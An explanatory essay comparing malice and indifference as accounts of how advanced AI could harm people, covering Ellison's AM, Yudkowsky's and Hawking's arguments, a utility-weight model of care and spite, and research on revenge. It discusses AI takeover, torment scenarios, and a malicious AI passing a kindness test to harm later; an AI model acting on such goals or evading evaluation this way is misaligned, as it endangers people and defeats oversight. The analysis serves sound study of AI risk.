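# Malice versus indifference as models of how advanced AI goes wrong

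## The machine that hates and the machine that does not care

Malice and indifference are two models of why an advanced AI might do people great harm. In the malice model, the machine wants people to be worse off as an end in itself. In the indifference model, the machine wants something else, gives no weight to how people fare, and harms them because they are in the way or because it can use what they are made of. Novels and films have mostly relied on malice. AI safety researchers have mostly predicted indifference, and many of them mention the hateful machine only to say that it is not what they mean.

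### AM

AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", is probably the purest hateful machine in fiction. The story appeared in the magazine *IF* in March 1967 and won a Hugo Award the next year. During a third world war, the United States, the Soviet Union and China each build an underground "Allied Mastercomputer" to direct their weapons and troops. The American one becomes conscious, absorbs the other two and kills almost everyone on Earth. It spares five people, makes them practically immortal and prevents them from killing themselves. By the time the main events begin, it has half starved and tormented them for 109 years. The five walk a hundred miles to ice caves where one of them believes there is canned food, but when they find the cans they have nothing to open them with. A fight breaks out, and Ted, the narrator, realises that AM cannot stop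 them from killing each other. He and a woman named Ellen kill the other three, and then Ted kills her. AM turns Ted into a soft, harmless blob and tampers with his sense of time to prolong his misery, and the story ends with him saying the words of its title.

Ellison explained AM's hatred by describing the computer as sentient and hugely capable but unable to go anywhere or do anything with its powers, and therefore bent on revenge against the species that built it. Ted gives a cruder explanation, that machines have always loathed the soft creatures who make them. The neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde, writing in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, found AM's motive the most problematic point in the story. Animals act to seek pleasure and avoid pain, but a conscious machine with no emotions might not do anything at all, she suggested. If it did have emotions, their origin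 would need explaining. In many stories, emotions simply appear together with self-awareness.

The plot depends on AM's hatred, though. A computer that only wanted humans gone could have killed them all in the war. AM keeps five of them alive, at some trouble to itself, because it hates them.

### Where the opposing claim comes from

The best-known statement of the indifference model comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His first long treatment was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design study nearly as long as a book. He called an AI "Friendly" if its actions benefit people and do not harm them, whatever goes on inside it. Early in the text, he explained that writers cast AIs as enemies, allies or comrades because drama needs a conflict, and the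 most obvious conflict is between two human wills. He traced these plots to human social instincts, and he thought hatred belonged with those instincts rather than with intelligence as such. He considered the "Evil Hollywood AI", such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films, plainly unFriendly and not very interesting.

An indifferent machine does appear in the opening pages, in an objection from a sceptic Yudkowsky imagined. The sceptic describes an AI with orders to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory. The AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, and humanity dies along the way. It acts because it needs more hardware, not out of ill will. Yudkowsky's fairly hopeful reply was that the story shocks people because everyone, including the sceptic, can tell that this behaviour is unfriendly. If someone could build an AI that fully understood whatever lets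 people make that judgement, the problem might not arise. At this stage he had not yet contrasted malice and indifference very sharply. In his abstract he listed them together, asking whether an AI's actions would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile".

Five years later Yudkowsky replaced the text. In a June 2006 email he announced a draft chapter as the new standard introduction to the subject and asked people to redirect their links to it. The August version of the draft, Yudkowsky (2006), has a sentence that resembles the later, famous one but is about evolution. Natural selection, he wrote, "isn't friendly, nor does it hate you", and it does not leave anyone alone, either. Biologists before the 1960s had often expected it to produce nice results and had invented reasons why it would, and he warned readers against doing the same with AI. He saw natural selection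 as one example of an "optimization process", meaning anything that reliably steers the world into a small target region out of a vast number of possibilities. Such a process can be very effective without having feelings about anybody.

"Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's academic collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The sentence that made the chapter famous comes late, in a passage about power and speed. Yudkowsky sketched one way a mind far faster than a human one could act in the physical world. The AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, and pays or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The mixture forms crude molecular machinery, which the AI uses to build better machinery. He estimated that the whole process would take about a week,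 but stressed that it was only something he had thought up. He argued that an AI that got this far would not need robot armies or blackmail, since it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. He wrote that this would kill everyone unless the AI specifically took into account what happens to living things and people.

In the printed version, the next sentence says that the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", and the trouble is that you are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Hardly anyone quotes it in that form. The usual version, which means the same thing, says that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", and some copies have "made of atoms" instead of "made out of atoms". The difference may go back to the draft, which had been online for two years when the printed version appeared.

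Quoting the sentence out of context does more damage than misquoting it. On its own, it sounds like a general fact about AIs, but in the chapter it describes an AI that can already rebuild the solar system and whose target leaves people out. A reader could accept the sentence and still doubt that any machine will acquire such power, or that its target will have no place for people. In the draft, Yudkowsky himself called skipping the second of these steps the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake: a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. "A powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so it will" has the same gap, because it goes from what the machine can do to what it will do without giving a motive. The sentence about atoms rules out hatred as the motive, but a separate argument is needed to show that the AI would have a different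 one.

The chapter also suggests that storytellers prefer an enemy of roughly human size because a good story needs an opponent strong enough to be frightening and weak enough to lose in the end. David's fight with Goliath meets that requirement, unlike "Goliath against a fruit fly." AM fits this pattern badly because it wins, though even Ellison left his characters one move that it could not block.

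### How the sentence spread

The idea reached a much larger public in October 2015, when the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions from Reddit users in *Science AMA Series* (2015). A teacher of AI had written that he ended up having "The Terminator Conversation" with every class. He would tell students that the danger lay in complicated code doing unexpected things, and they would answer that Hawking, according to the newspapers, believed in evil AI. Hawking agreed that the newspapers had misrepresented him. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he replied, in an answer that the physicist Max Tegmark reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015). Hawking explained that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals did not match their own. He compared humanity to ants whose anthill a hydroelectric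 project is about to flood, even though the person in charge does not hate ants.

Hawking's ants and Yudkowsky's atoms both illustrate indifference, but the deaths they describe differ slightly. The ants die as a side effect of building a dam, since the builders have no use for them. In Yudkowsky's version, people are raw material, and destroying them is part of the plan. The ants could survive if the dam were built somewhere else, but an AI that wanted people's atoms would have a reason to collect them wherever they were.

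Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, carries the anthill passage in nearly the same words as Hawking, who sat on its scientific advisory board. Its page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* dismisses the fear of machines turning evil as a "red herring". A companion page, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, states that most researchers think a superintelligent AI is unlikely to show human emotions like love or hate, but cites no survey to support this. The dangers it considers more likely are an AI that people have built to do something devastating, such as an autonomous weapon, and an AI that finds a destructive way of doing a beneficial task. AM, the computer in Ellison's story, began as the first of these. Even without its hatred, it would still command three nuclear arsenals, which the institute would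 count as a serious danger.

The sentence was well enough known by 2019 to be used as the title of British journalist Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), a book about the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Book Review* called it the first book-length study of them. Robyn Mak's *Why an AI apocalypse could happen*, a review for Reuters, opened with the quotation itself. Chivers thought it a mistake to picture AI in human terms, which people do because the human mind is the only general intelligence they have ever met. He considered the chance of disaster small but too large to ignore. In an extract published on an economics blog, Marginal Revolution's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), he credited the rationalists with making AI a mainstream worry that "sensible, grown-up people" discuss.

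Yudkowsky returned to the theme in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, also of MIRI. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they reject a bad argument for their own side. Some people predict that AIs will resent having worked hard without pay and will take revenge. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry that produces vengefulness in humans. They just as firmly reject the opposite picture, of a mindless machine that carries on with its task and never realises that people wanted something different. A capable enough AI, they write, would know exactly what its operators meant, but they worry that it would not care. The hope in the 2001 text had rested on an AI that understood human judgements about friendliness. In the later book, a capable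 AI acquires that understanding almost automatically, but this does not ensure that it will be friendly. They expect an AI "much more likely to be indifferent to humanity", which kills people "as a side effect or stepping stone" while it pursues its own ends.

Their critics may agree with them about hatred. The reviewer in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, who also worries seriously about superintelligent AI, accepts that the AI in the book is alien and not malicious, and quotes the old sentence, calling it "memetic". The reviewer focuses on another premise, the intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself very quickly until it is far beyond human control. This is perhaps the most disputed idea among people who take the danger seriously, and the book's story depends on it, as did the 2008 passage in which the sentence first appeared in print.

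### Some terms

When AI safety researchers say that a machine has a "goal", they are not implying that it has feelings. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a heat-seeking missile. The simplest way to describe its flight is to say that its goal is to hit the target, and that description is enough for someone trying to escape it. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 without any passion for chess or wish to prove itself.

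A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. Most people want money instrumentally. Much of the argument for indifference depends on this distinction, which Yudkowsky used in a challenge to the economist Bryan Caplan, who published it with his replies (Caplan, 2016). Yudkowsky imagined a machine whose terminal goal is to make paperclips. It does not hate anyone, but it can turn the atoms in a human body into paperclips, so it makes fewer paperclips for every person it leaves alive. Getting those atoms is an instrumental goal. Hawking, crediting the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, wrote on Reddit that an extremely intelligent AI will probably try to survive and gather resources whatever its terminal goal is, since both improve its chances of achieving that goal.

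A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number showing how much an agent prefers it. Suppose the paperclip machine's utility function just counts paperclips. A world with 1,000 paperclips and eight billion people scores 1,000. A world with 1,001 paperclips and no people scores 1,001, so the machine slightly prefers the empty world, solely because of the extra paperclip. Utility functions are a theoretical tool, and nobody has written one into the AI systems people use today, but they let us say exactly what it would mean for a machine to hate.

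An AI takeover happens when AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. AM carries one out, and the paperclip machine would too if it could. This definition doesn't specify what happens to people afterwards. Many writers assume that they die. Others worry about suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Ellison's story would not strictly qualify, because AM torments only five people, but it shows how severe the suffering might be if an AI did something comparable to billions of minds, or to far more than have ever lived.

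Most of the writing behind the sentence about atoms is older than the language models that now dominate AI, and it concerns machines in general. A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Developers train it in two broad stages. In pretraining, they run it through an enormous quantity of text, most of it by human authors, and after each guess they adjust the numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more likely. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts, and how different sorts of people talk, including angry and cruel ones. It can then continue almost any kind of text, a villain's monologue as readily as a recipe. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller amount of chosen material. They may show it examples of a helpful assistant at work, or have it produce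 answers, score them, and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples has also made some models behave badly in general, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment.

Training networks on human writing complicates the old contrast between malice and indifference. In 2006, Yudkowsky could say that a machine mind had no more reason to share human emotions than natural selection had. But such a network has at least learned to produce speech like AM's, whatever that implies about its goals.

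Another difficulty, unrelated to language models, is that rejecting the hateful machine may not rule out the outcome it stood for. AM combines a motive, hatred, with an outcome, in which people live on in a torment they cannot end. The arguments from Yudkowsky to Hawking address the motive. They replace AM with a machine that kills people for their atoms or floods them out like ants, and dead people do not suffer. But a machine that hates nobody might still cause such torment if a fault reversed its goal, if it found a use for simulated minds that can feel pain, if it threatened someone with the worst thing it could do and then carried out the threat, or if it obeyed a cruel owner.

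## What malice and indifference mean for a machine

In ordinary use, "hatred" covers both a feeling about an enemy and a preference that the enemy be worse off. People usually have both at once and seldom need to tell them apart. But nobody knows whether any machine feels anything, so a definition of malice that depended on feeling would not help predict what a machine will do.

### Hatred as a feeling, hatred as a preference

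In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume distinguished hatred from the desire for the hated person's misery. He held that the two occur together only because nature happens to have joined them. Love and hatred, he wrote, "might have been unattended with any such desires", and he saw no contradiction in love accompanied by a wish to cause misery. If the link is an accident of human nature, a machine could wish to cause misery without feeling hatred.

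The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a 1996 game in which an early version of Deep Blue gave up a pawn against Kasparov, who called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". The program had found the move by searching through an enormous number of positions. A machine could find the most hurtful thing to say to somebody in much the same way, and that person would probably take it for hatred.

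The preference also takes two forms. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle distinguished the angry man, who wants his victim to feel pain, from the hater, who wants his victim to cease to exist and does not mind whether he feels anything. AM, the computer in Ellison's story, is angry in this sense. Aristotle added that anger ends when its target dies, because the dead feel no pain, and that Odysseus would not have considered himself avenged unless the Cyclops knew who had blinded him and why. AM keeps its anger going by not letting its victims die. In other ways it fits Aristotle's account of hatred, which time does not cure and which can extend to a whole class of people. The word "malice" covers both wishes, but a powerful machine with the hater's wish would drive humanity extinct, while one with the angry man's wish would keep people alive to suffer, as AM does with Ted.

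Malice here means only preferring, for its own sake, that others be worse off. Indifference means giving no weight to how others fare. A machine could have either without being conscious.

### A weight on human welfare

A short formula makes the definitions exact:

U = G + cW

An AI's utility for an outcome can be written as U = G + cW, where G is how far the outcome advances the AI's own goal, such as making paperclips, W is how well off people are, and c is the weight the AI gives to W. The AI cares about people to some degree if c is positive, is indifferent to them if c is zero, and is malicious if c is negative.

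Economists have used formulas like this for people. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, treated each player as valuing their own money plus a weighted amount of their opponent's, and called players altruistic, selfish or spiteful depending on whether the weight was positive, zero or negative. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, a more theoretical paper, uses the same categories and shows that a group of altruists can sometimes end up worse off than a selfish group. So a positive weight describes what an agent wants but doesn't guarantee a good result. In Levine's model, G is the player's own money, whereas an AI's G need not benefit the AI at all.

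Suppose an AI has a project and can do one of three things. It can leave people alone, which slightly hampers the project because they take up room and resources. It can kill them, which doesn't hamper the project. Or it can keep them alive in torment, which takes effort away from the project. Death counts as zero welfare and torment as far below zero, since some lives are much worse than no life.

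| Weight c | Leave people alone (G = 99, W = 100) | Kill them (G = 100, W = 0) | Torment them (G = 90, W = −1000) | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 101 | 100 | 70 | leaves them alone |
| 0 | 99 | 100 | 90 | kills them |
| −0.005 | 98.5 | 100 | 95 | kills them |
| −0.02 | 97 | 100 | 110 | torments them |

Leaving people alone instead of killing them lowers G by 1 unit and raises W by 100, so the AI does so only if c is above 0.01. Tormenting them instead of killing them lowers G by 10 units and W by 1,000, so the AI does so only if c is below −0.01. These are small weights. An AI with c = 0.02 would give up one unit of its own goal only if people gained more than 50 units of welfare. That would look extremely selfish in a human being, but this AI would still leave everyone alive.

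How large the weight must be depends on how much G the AI would lose by sparing people. If it would lose only a thousandth of a unit, a weight just above 0.00001 would be enough, which is why researchers argue over whether very slight care would save humanity. The number also depends on the units, as Levine pointed out about his own coefficient. Anyone who measures W on a scale with ten times as many points has to divide c by ten to describe the same AI.

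Weak malice can look like indifference. The AI with c = −0.005 wants people to be worse off, but tormenting them would lower G too much, so it kills them, as the indifferent AI does. (Weak care is just as hard to see: at c = 0.005 the AI also kills everyone.) Now suppose that torment gives G = 98 instead of 90. The weakly malicious AI scores torment at 103 and switches to it from killing, although its values have not changed. Anyone who had concluded from the killing that the AI was indifferent would not expect the switch.

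In principle, a better test is to offer the AI two plans that serve its goal equally well, one kinder to people than the other. An AI that cares picks the kinder plan, a malicious one picks the crueller plan, and an indifferent one has no preference. The test may not work on real AIs, because a malicious AI that recognised it could choose the kinder plan and wait for a later chance to do harm.

Even if we knew for certain that c is zero, we could not rule out the worst outcome. If keeping people in misery served the goal slightly better than anything else, say with G = 101, the indifferent AI would torment them. In the original example it doesn't, but only because of the numbers chosen for G.

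A malicious AI also needs knowledge that an indifferent one does not. When c is zero, the AI multiplies W by zero, so it does not need to work out what W is. A malicious AI has to know that torment is worse for people than death, and which things they find painful or humiliating. If it were badly wrong about human welfare, it might benefit people while trying to harm them. An AI that cares about people needs the same knowledge and differs only in the sign of c. An indifferent AI may well acquire this knowledge too, because it is useful for predicting and persuading people, so having it is not evidence of malice.

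### Malice and its neighbours

Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, sorted human motives in nearly the same way. Hassan (2025), in *The Poison in the Snake's Fang*, describes his three basic incentives: compassion, egoism and malice. The egoist's maxim is to help no one, and to "harm everyone if it brings you advantage". The malicious person's is "Harm everyone to the extent that you can." Hassan illustrates the difference with the film *Reservoir Dogs*, in which two robbers are willing to shoot anyone who blocks their escape but are appalled by a third, Mr. Blonde, who tortures a policeman for amusement. (The distinction even has some footing inside a language model: Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, read self-interest and intent to harm separately from a model's internal activity, though only as motives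 it attributed to a character in a story.)

Hassan argues that Mr. Blonde's enjoyment does not make him an egoist, and draws on Joseph Butler's argument about kindness. Butler held that a person who takes pleasure in helping others must already care how they fare, and the pleasure is a by-product. In the same way, nobody could enjoy a victim's pain without first taking an interest in how the victim feels. This matters even more for a machine, because it means that malice does not require pleasure.

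**Spite** is willingness to give up something of value in order to make another agent worse off. The AI with c = −0.02 acts spitefully when it gives up 10 units of G to torment people. The one with c = −0.005 would give up at most 5 units for the same amount of misery. People and machines can also behave spitefully for reasons other than malice. *neuralFOMO* (2025) records a game in which the language model Qwen-3-30B began by cooperating, then gave up four points to lower the score of an opponent who had made an aggressive move. Its aim may have been to make the opponent lose points or only to come out ahead, and one move is not enough to tell which. Spite can also be a bargaining strategy, in which case the agent may not wish to harm anyone.

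*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines spite as a terminal preference for frustrating other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. This is close to what malice means here. The definition covers ill will towards everyone, towards a particular group, or towards those who have done wrong, but excludes punishment that an agent uses only for its effects.

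**Revenge** depends on something the other party did. Hume classed ill will caused by an injury as revenge rather than malice. In the formula, c starts at zero or above and drops below zero after the injury.

Levine needed a similar adjustment to explain how people play the ultimatum game. One player demands a share of $10, and the other either accepts the rest or refuses, in which case neither gets anything. A player who turns down $3 to deny the other $7 is acting consistently with the simple formula only if c is below about −0.43, which is a lot of ill will towards an anonymous stranger. Levine found that fixed weights could account for the refusals, but then the players making demands, who come from the same population, should have asked for much more than they did. The results fitted better when he let each player's weight depend on how generous or spiteful the opponent seemed. He was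 describing people, but an AI whose weight changed in the same way could treat everyone well for years and turn malicious after a single provocation.

Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, defines **sadism** as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, whether or not the sadist enjoys it. This is narrower than malice in one respect, since cheating someone out of an inheritance they never hear about could satisfy malice but would cause no suffering. But a sadist who wants more suffering in general might be as happy to create new victims as to hurt existing ones. Buhler also warns that many acts only look sadistic. Spectators at a bullfight may admire the skill and feel no sympathy for the bull, and a cat that plays with a bird probably does not care that the bird is suffering.

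**Contempt** is a low opinion of others' worth. It moves c closer to zero, but not necessarily past it. Someone who despises beggars may step over them every morning without wanting them to be colder or hungrier.

**Recklessness** and **negligence** are faults in how an agent handles risk, and even an agent with a positive c can have them. A reckless agent knows that it might do serious harm and goes ahead without a good enough reason. For example, the AI with c = 0.02 leaves people alone when the alternative is certain to kill them. But if a plan gives G = 100 and carries some chance of killing everyone, the AI will accept any chance below 50%, because the extra unit of G outweighs the expected loss. A negligent agent fails to notice a danger that it could and should have noticed, so it might kill people even if it cares a great deal about them.

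### Five cases

Most soldiers stop shooting when the enemy surrenders, and some will bandage the people they have just wounded. They had no wish to harm anyone for its own sake, so their earlier conduct was instrumental hostility, however violent it was. A soldier who goes on killing prisoners, even at the risk of a court martial, is much more likely to be acting from malice.

A factory farmer may cause far more suffering than the soldier, with even less ill will. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) uses factory farming to illustrate "incidental harm", where suffering is a by-product of an efficient way to reach some goal. The people responsible either do not care, or would prefer a painless method in theory but won't pay for it. In the formula, their weights are zero or slightly positive, and the animals live in the same conditions either way. The farmer may watch the animals' health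 closely, but this belongs under G because the only reason is that sick animals lose money. Hassan contrasts Schopenhauer with Hannah Arendt, who argued that ordinary bureaucrats can commit atrocities because they obey and fail to imagine other people's point of view.

Hawking's builder floods an anthill to make a dam. He is indifferent if he knows about the ants and goes ahead because they do not matter to him. If he never checked the site, he is at most negligent, and may care about ants. If he suspected there was a nest and went ahead anyway, he was reckless. The ants drown in all three cases. To show malice, he would have to do something like carry water to a nest outside the site to drown the ants there.

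The paperclip maximizer gives human survival a weight of exactly zero because the thought experiment defines it that way. If two plans produce the same number of paperclips but only one leaves humanity alive, the maximizer has no preference between them, and an irrelevant detail could decide which one it chooses.

AM is malicious by any of these standards. It would refuse to be kinder even if it had nothing to lose, it works to keep its victims alive, and it knows what hurts them. Ellison described its motive as revenge on the species that made it, which would not be malice on Hume's definition. But AM punishes five people for what their species did. For anyone subject to it, ill will toward all humans because of what some of them once did is the same as unconditional malice.

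### Where the formula fails

The formula gives every unit of welfare the same value, however many units there are. Levine thought this reasonable for the small sums in his experiments but obviously unsuitable for large stakes. The formula also does not fit Aristotle's hater. He wants his enemies gone, so the formula would have to give their welfare a negative weight, but a large enough negative weight would make him prefer their torment to their death, and he has no interest in torment. A single W also combines everyone's welfare, although an agent might care for its owner, ignore strangers and wish one group harm.

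A more basic problem is that an agent may not have a stable utility function. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough that a utility ranking fitted to some of them predicted about 94% of the rest. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Telling the models to try hard raised the figure to 77%, and calling them "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised it to 61%. The stakes had some effect, since the models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. Still, a weight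 estimated from a model's choices may be a poor guide to what the model will work for.

The effect of the word "world-class" also suggests that a language model can take on different personas. A persona is a consistent character that the model learned from its training text, and a sentence of instructions is often enough to change it. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that tell a model it is a "generous" or an "egoistic" decision maker before it divides $100 with another player. If the same network can play a saint in one conversation and AM in the next, then c is a property of the persona, and the network has no single value of c.

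Researchers can still estimate c for one persona at a time, but they will find malice only if their formula allows for it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses persona prompts to give models different preferences and fits a utility formula to their choices in games. The formula defines altruism as the share of the total weight on money that goes to the partner's payoff. This share runs from 0 to 1, so it can't be negative. A separate term can capture a taste for inequality, but no term captures a plain wish for the partner to have less.

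## The argument that an AI would have no reason to hate

In the formula U = G + cW, the AI's weight on human welfare, c, can be negative. Anyone who expects an AI to be indifferent therefore has to explain why c would not fall below zero. The usual explanation is that hatred is a human trait, and that expecting it from a machine is anthropomorphism, or mistakenly treating the machine as human.

The argument has four steps. First, human hatred and vengefulness are adaptations, which natural selection produced because they helped our ancestors deal with other people. Second, developers make an AI by a different process, which need not reproduce these traits. Third, intelligence does not require them, since an agent can predict and plan without bearing a grudge. Fourth, people expect them in a machine anyway, because they ordinarily predict another mind by imagining themselves in its place.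 This last step explains the expectation but does not show that AIs lack hatred.

### A punch in the nose

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined someone punching a young AI in the nose. A human would feel a rush of adrenaline and make a fist before thinking. The AI would notice only that something unwelcome had happened, and might decide not to stand there next time. With a little more experience of people, it might ask whether the punch was necessary and whether it should punch itself occasionally.

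Retaliation would be a strange idea for an AI to arrive at from scratch, because hurting a human who had punched it in the nose would not repair the nose. The AI would have to work out that the attacker meant to do damage, that the target was "the AI" and not some component of it, and that people are less likely to punch those who punch back. A clever AI could work this out, but it would then retaliate only when doing so served goals it already had, which makes revenge "just another subgoal", or an instrumental goal in the terms used here. The human urge to hit back is a complicated mechanism, and Yudkowsky thought it no more likely to appear in source code by itself than a pizza is to grow on a palm tree.

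He dismissed robot rebellions for the same reason. People resent low status because, for millions of years, tribal politics helped decide who got food and mates. He and Soares still reason this way in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they reject the prediction that overworked AIs will take revenge. They object that it assumes "without further argument" that an AI would have humanlike emotions, but this leaves open the possibility that someone could provide such an argument.

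Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of the error comes from old science fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. An insect from another planet would have no more reason to desire a woman than to desire a pine tree. In his 2008 chapter, he suggested that the artist had never thought about the monster's mind at all, and had treated the woman's attractiveness as a property of the woman, which any creature would notice. The later account with Soares puts more stress on how people predict each other. We cannot simulate another brain cell by cell, so we get our own brain to act the part. This works fairly well on other humans, but when the artist tried it on the monster, the monster came out with the artist's tastes. (The covers never showed men carrying off scantily clad giant bugs.)

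The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, quotes the passage about the monster and argues that an AI could be stranger than an alien. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, and it might resent free-riders if it came from a social species. An AI need not care about any of these at all. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that only wanted to count the grains of sand on a beach than one with human values.

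This reasoning applies to kindness as well as hatred. Shanahan (2012) points out in *Satori Before Singularity* that popular stories offer either a benevolent AI or a psychopathic one, and that both are human stereotypes. Someone who on these grounds rejects AM, the tormentor in Ellison's story, as a model of AI must also reject the loyal robot.

### What revenge does for people

A good deal of research supports the claim that vengefulness is an adaptation, although revenge can look like a defect. According to an essay in Prospect, the economist Robert Frank opened his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* with a massacre from the feud between two American families, the Hatfields and the McCoys. The killers gained nothing and brought further revenge on themselves. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises Frank's explanation, which is that emotions commit people to actions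 they would reject if they calculated the consequences. Suppose that someone has cheated you and that punishing them would cost more than you could recover. A calculating person lets it go, and cheats soon learn that they can safely rob that person. An angry person punishes the cheat anyway and loses by it that time, but gains a reputation that deters other cheats.

Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, compared this kind of passion to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a network of buried bombs that will go off automatically if anyone attacks the Soviet Union. The machine deters only if nobody can switch it off and the enemy knows that it exists. Pinker thought that vengeance, likewise, must be hard to control and known to others, which may be why people in places without police defend their honour so publicly. He guessed that angry faces are difficult to fake because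 this gives other people grounds to believe the threat.

Anger also leads people to punish on behalf of a group. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had volunteers play a game in which each could put money into a common pot. The experimenters enlarged the pot and divided it equally, so a selfish player did best by contributing nothing and taking a share of the others' money. In one version, players could then pay to fine each other. They gained nothing material by doing so, but they imposed fines anyway, mostly on free-riders. The threat of a fine immediately raised average contributions from a little over half of the players' money to nearly 60%. Cooperation flourished when players could punish but broke down when they couldn't, and the evidence suggested that they punished free-riders out of anger.

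Paying to make someone else poorer is spite, strictly speaking, but here it made the group better off. People also seem to enjoy it. *"An Eye for an Eye"?* reviews brain-imaging work that links retaliation against unfair treatment with activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in anticipating rewards. The link is stronger when the punishment has a real effect. So punishers may want to punish for its own sake, even though natural selection favoured that desire because of its consequences.

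Hatred may have a different function from anger. Zhang (2023), in *A neurocomputational variable on welfare tradeoffs*, draws on a theory in which each person's brain sets a weight on other people's welfare relative to their own, much like c. Anger responds to someone whose weight on *you* is too low and pushes them to raise it, often through loud argument. Hatred responds to someone who does well only at your expense, such as a rival for the same position. Arguing with that person is pointless, so hatred sets your own weight on them below zero and moves you to get rid of them, by violence or by destroying their reputation. This is close to Aristotle's contrast between the angry man and the hater. Zhang applied the theory to online abuse in an opinion article and had not finished testing it. The account of anger has better support. *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*,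 for example, found that "dark" personality traits make little difference to how anger works, as expected if nearly everybody has the same mechanism.

*Emotions as strategic signals* criticizes the game theory behind Frank's theory, which requires an agent to bind itself to an action that will be against its interests when the time comes. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, by contrast, treats commitment as the key to human departures from selfishness and finds it surprising that Frank's work has had so little influence. This dispute is about how revenge was beneficial. The argument that an AI would have no reason to hate needs only the weaker claim that revenge somehow benefited animals that had to live with one another, which seems fairly secure. Retaliation occurs in many social species, according to *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness*, and in humans it varies with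 kinship, as an evolved trait would. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* reports that people feel less anger at a criminal who is their relative, and more when the victim is.

An AI that wanted the atoms in human bodies could get them only by harming people. A human in that kind of conflict might come to hate the other side, but the AI would not need hatred to recognize that people were in its way.

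### Could training produce a grudge?

Although an AI has no ancestors, its training might reward the same behaviour that natural selection did. Pinker retells a thought experiment by the biologist Richard Dawkins about birds that cannot reach the ticks on top of their own heads. Birds that groom everyone lose out to cheats, who accept grooming but never return it. Birds that refuse to groom only those who have refused them will prosper once there are a few of them, and after that the cheats cannot take over. For this to work, the birds must meet repeatedly, recognise each other and remember who did what, and the benefit to the receiver must outweigh the burden on the giver. Software agents could meet all of these conditions. If a developer trained a population of them to trade and compete over thousands of rounds, those that held grudges might well score highest.

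In 2001, Yudkowsky considered whether people might breed AIs by artificial evolution. He expected this not to produce selfishness if each candidate took a cognitive test alone, because selfishness does not help anyone pass a test. Much of the training of language models is closer to this test than to birds interacting in a flock, since developers score a model on its own answers. Yudkowsky thought that breeding a machine that deceived itself in its own favour, as people do, would require candidates to compete and cooperate, have chances to lie, and show outward signs of sincerity that were hard to fake. He thought that nobody could set this up by accident, and that doing it deliberately would take recklessness "far above and beyond the call of mad science". Grudges need much less to develop, and having agents bargain with each other for reward might be enough.

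Even so, an AI that learned to retaliate might do it only as a means to some other goal. Yudkowsky argued that a machine would gain little from making retaliation an instinct or a terminal goal. Brain cells fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, so people need reactions prepared in advance. A computer performs billions of steps a second, so it can work out each time whether retaliating is worthwhile.

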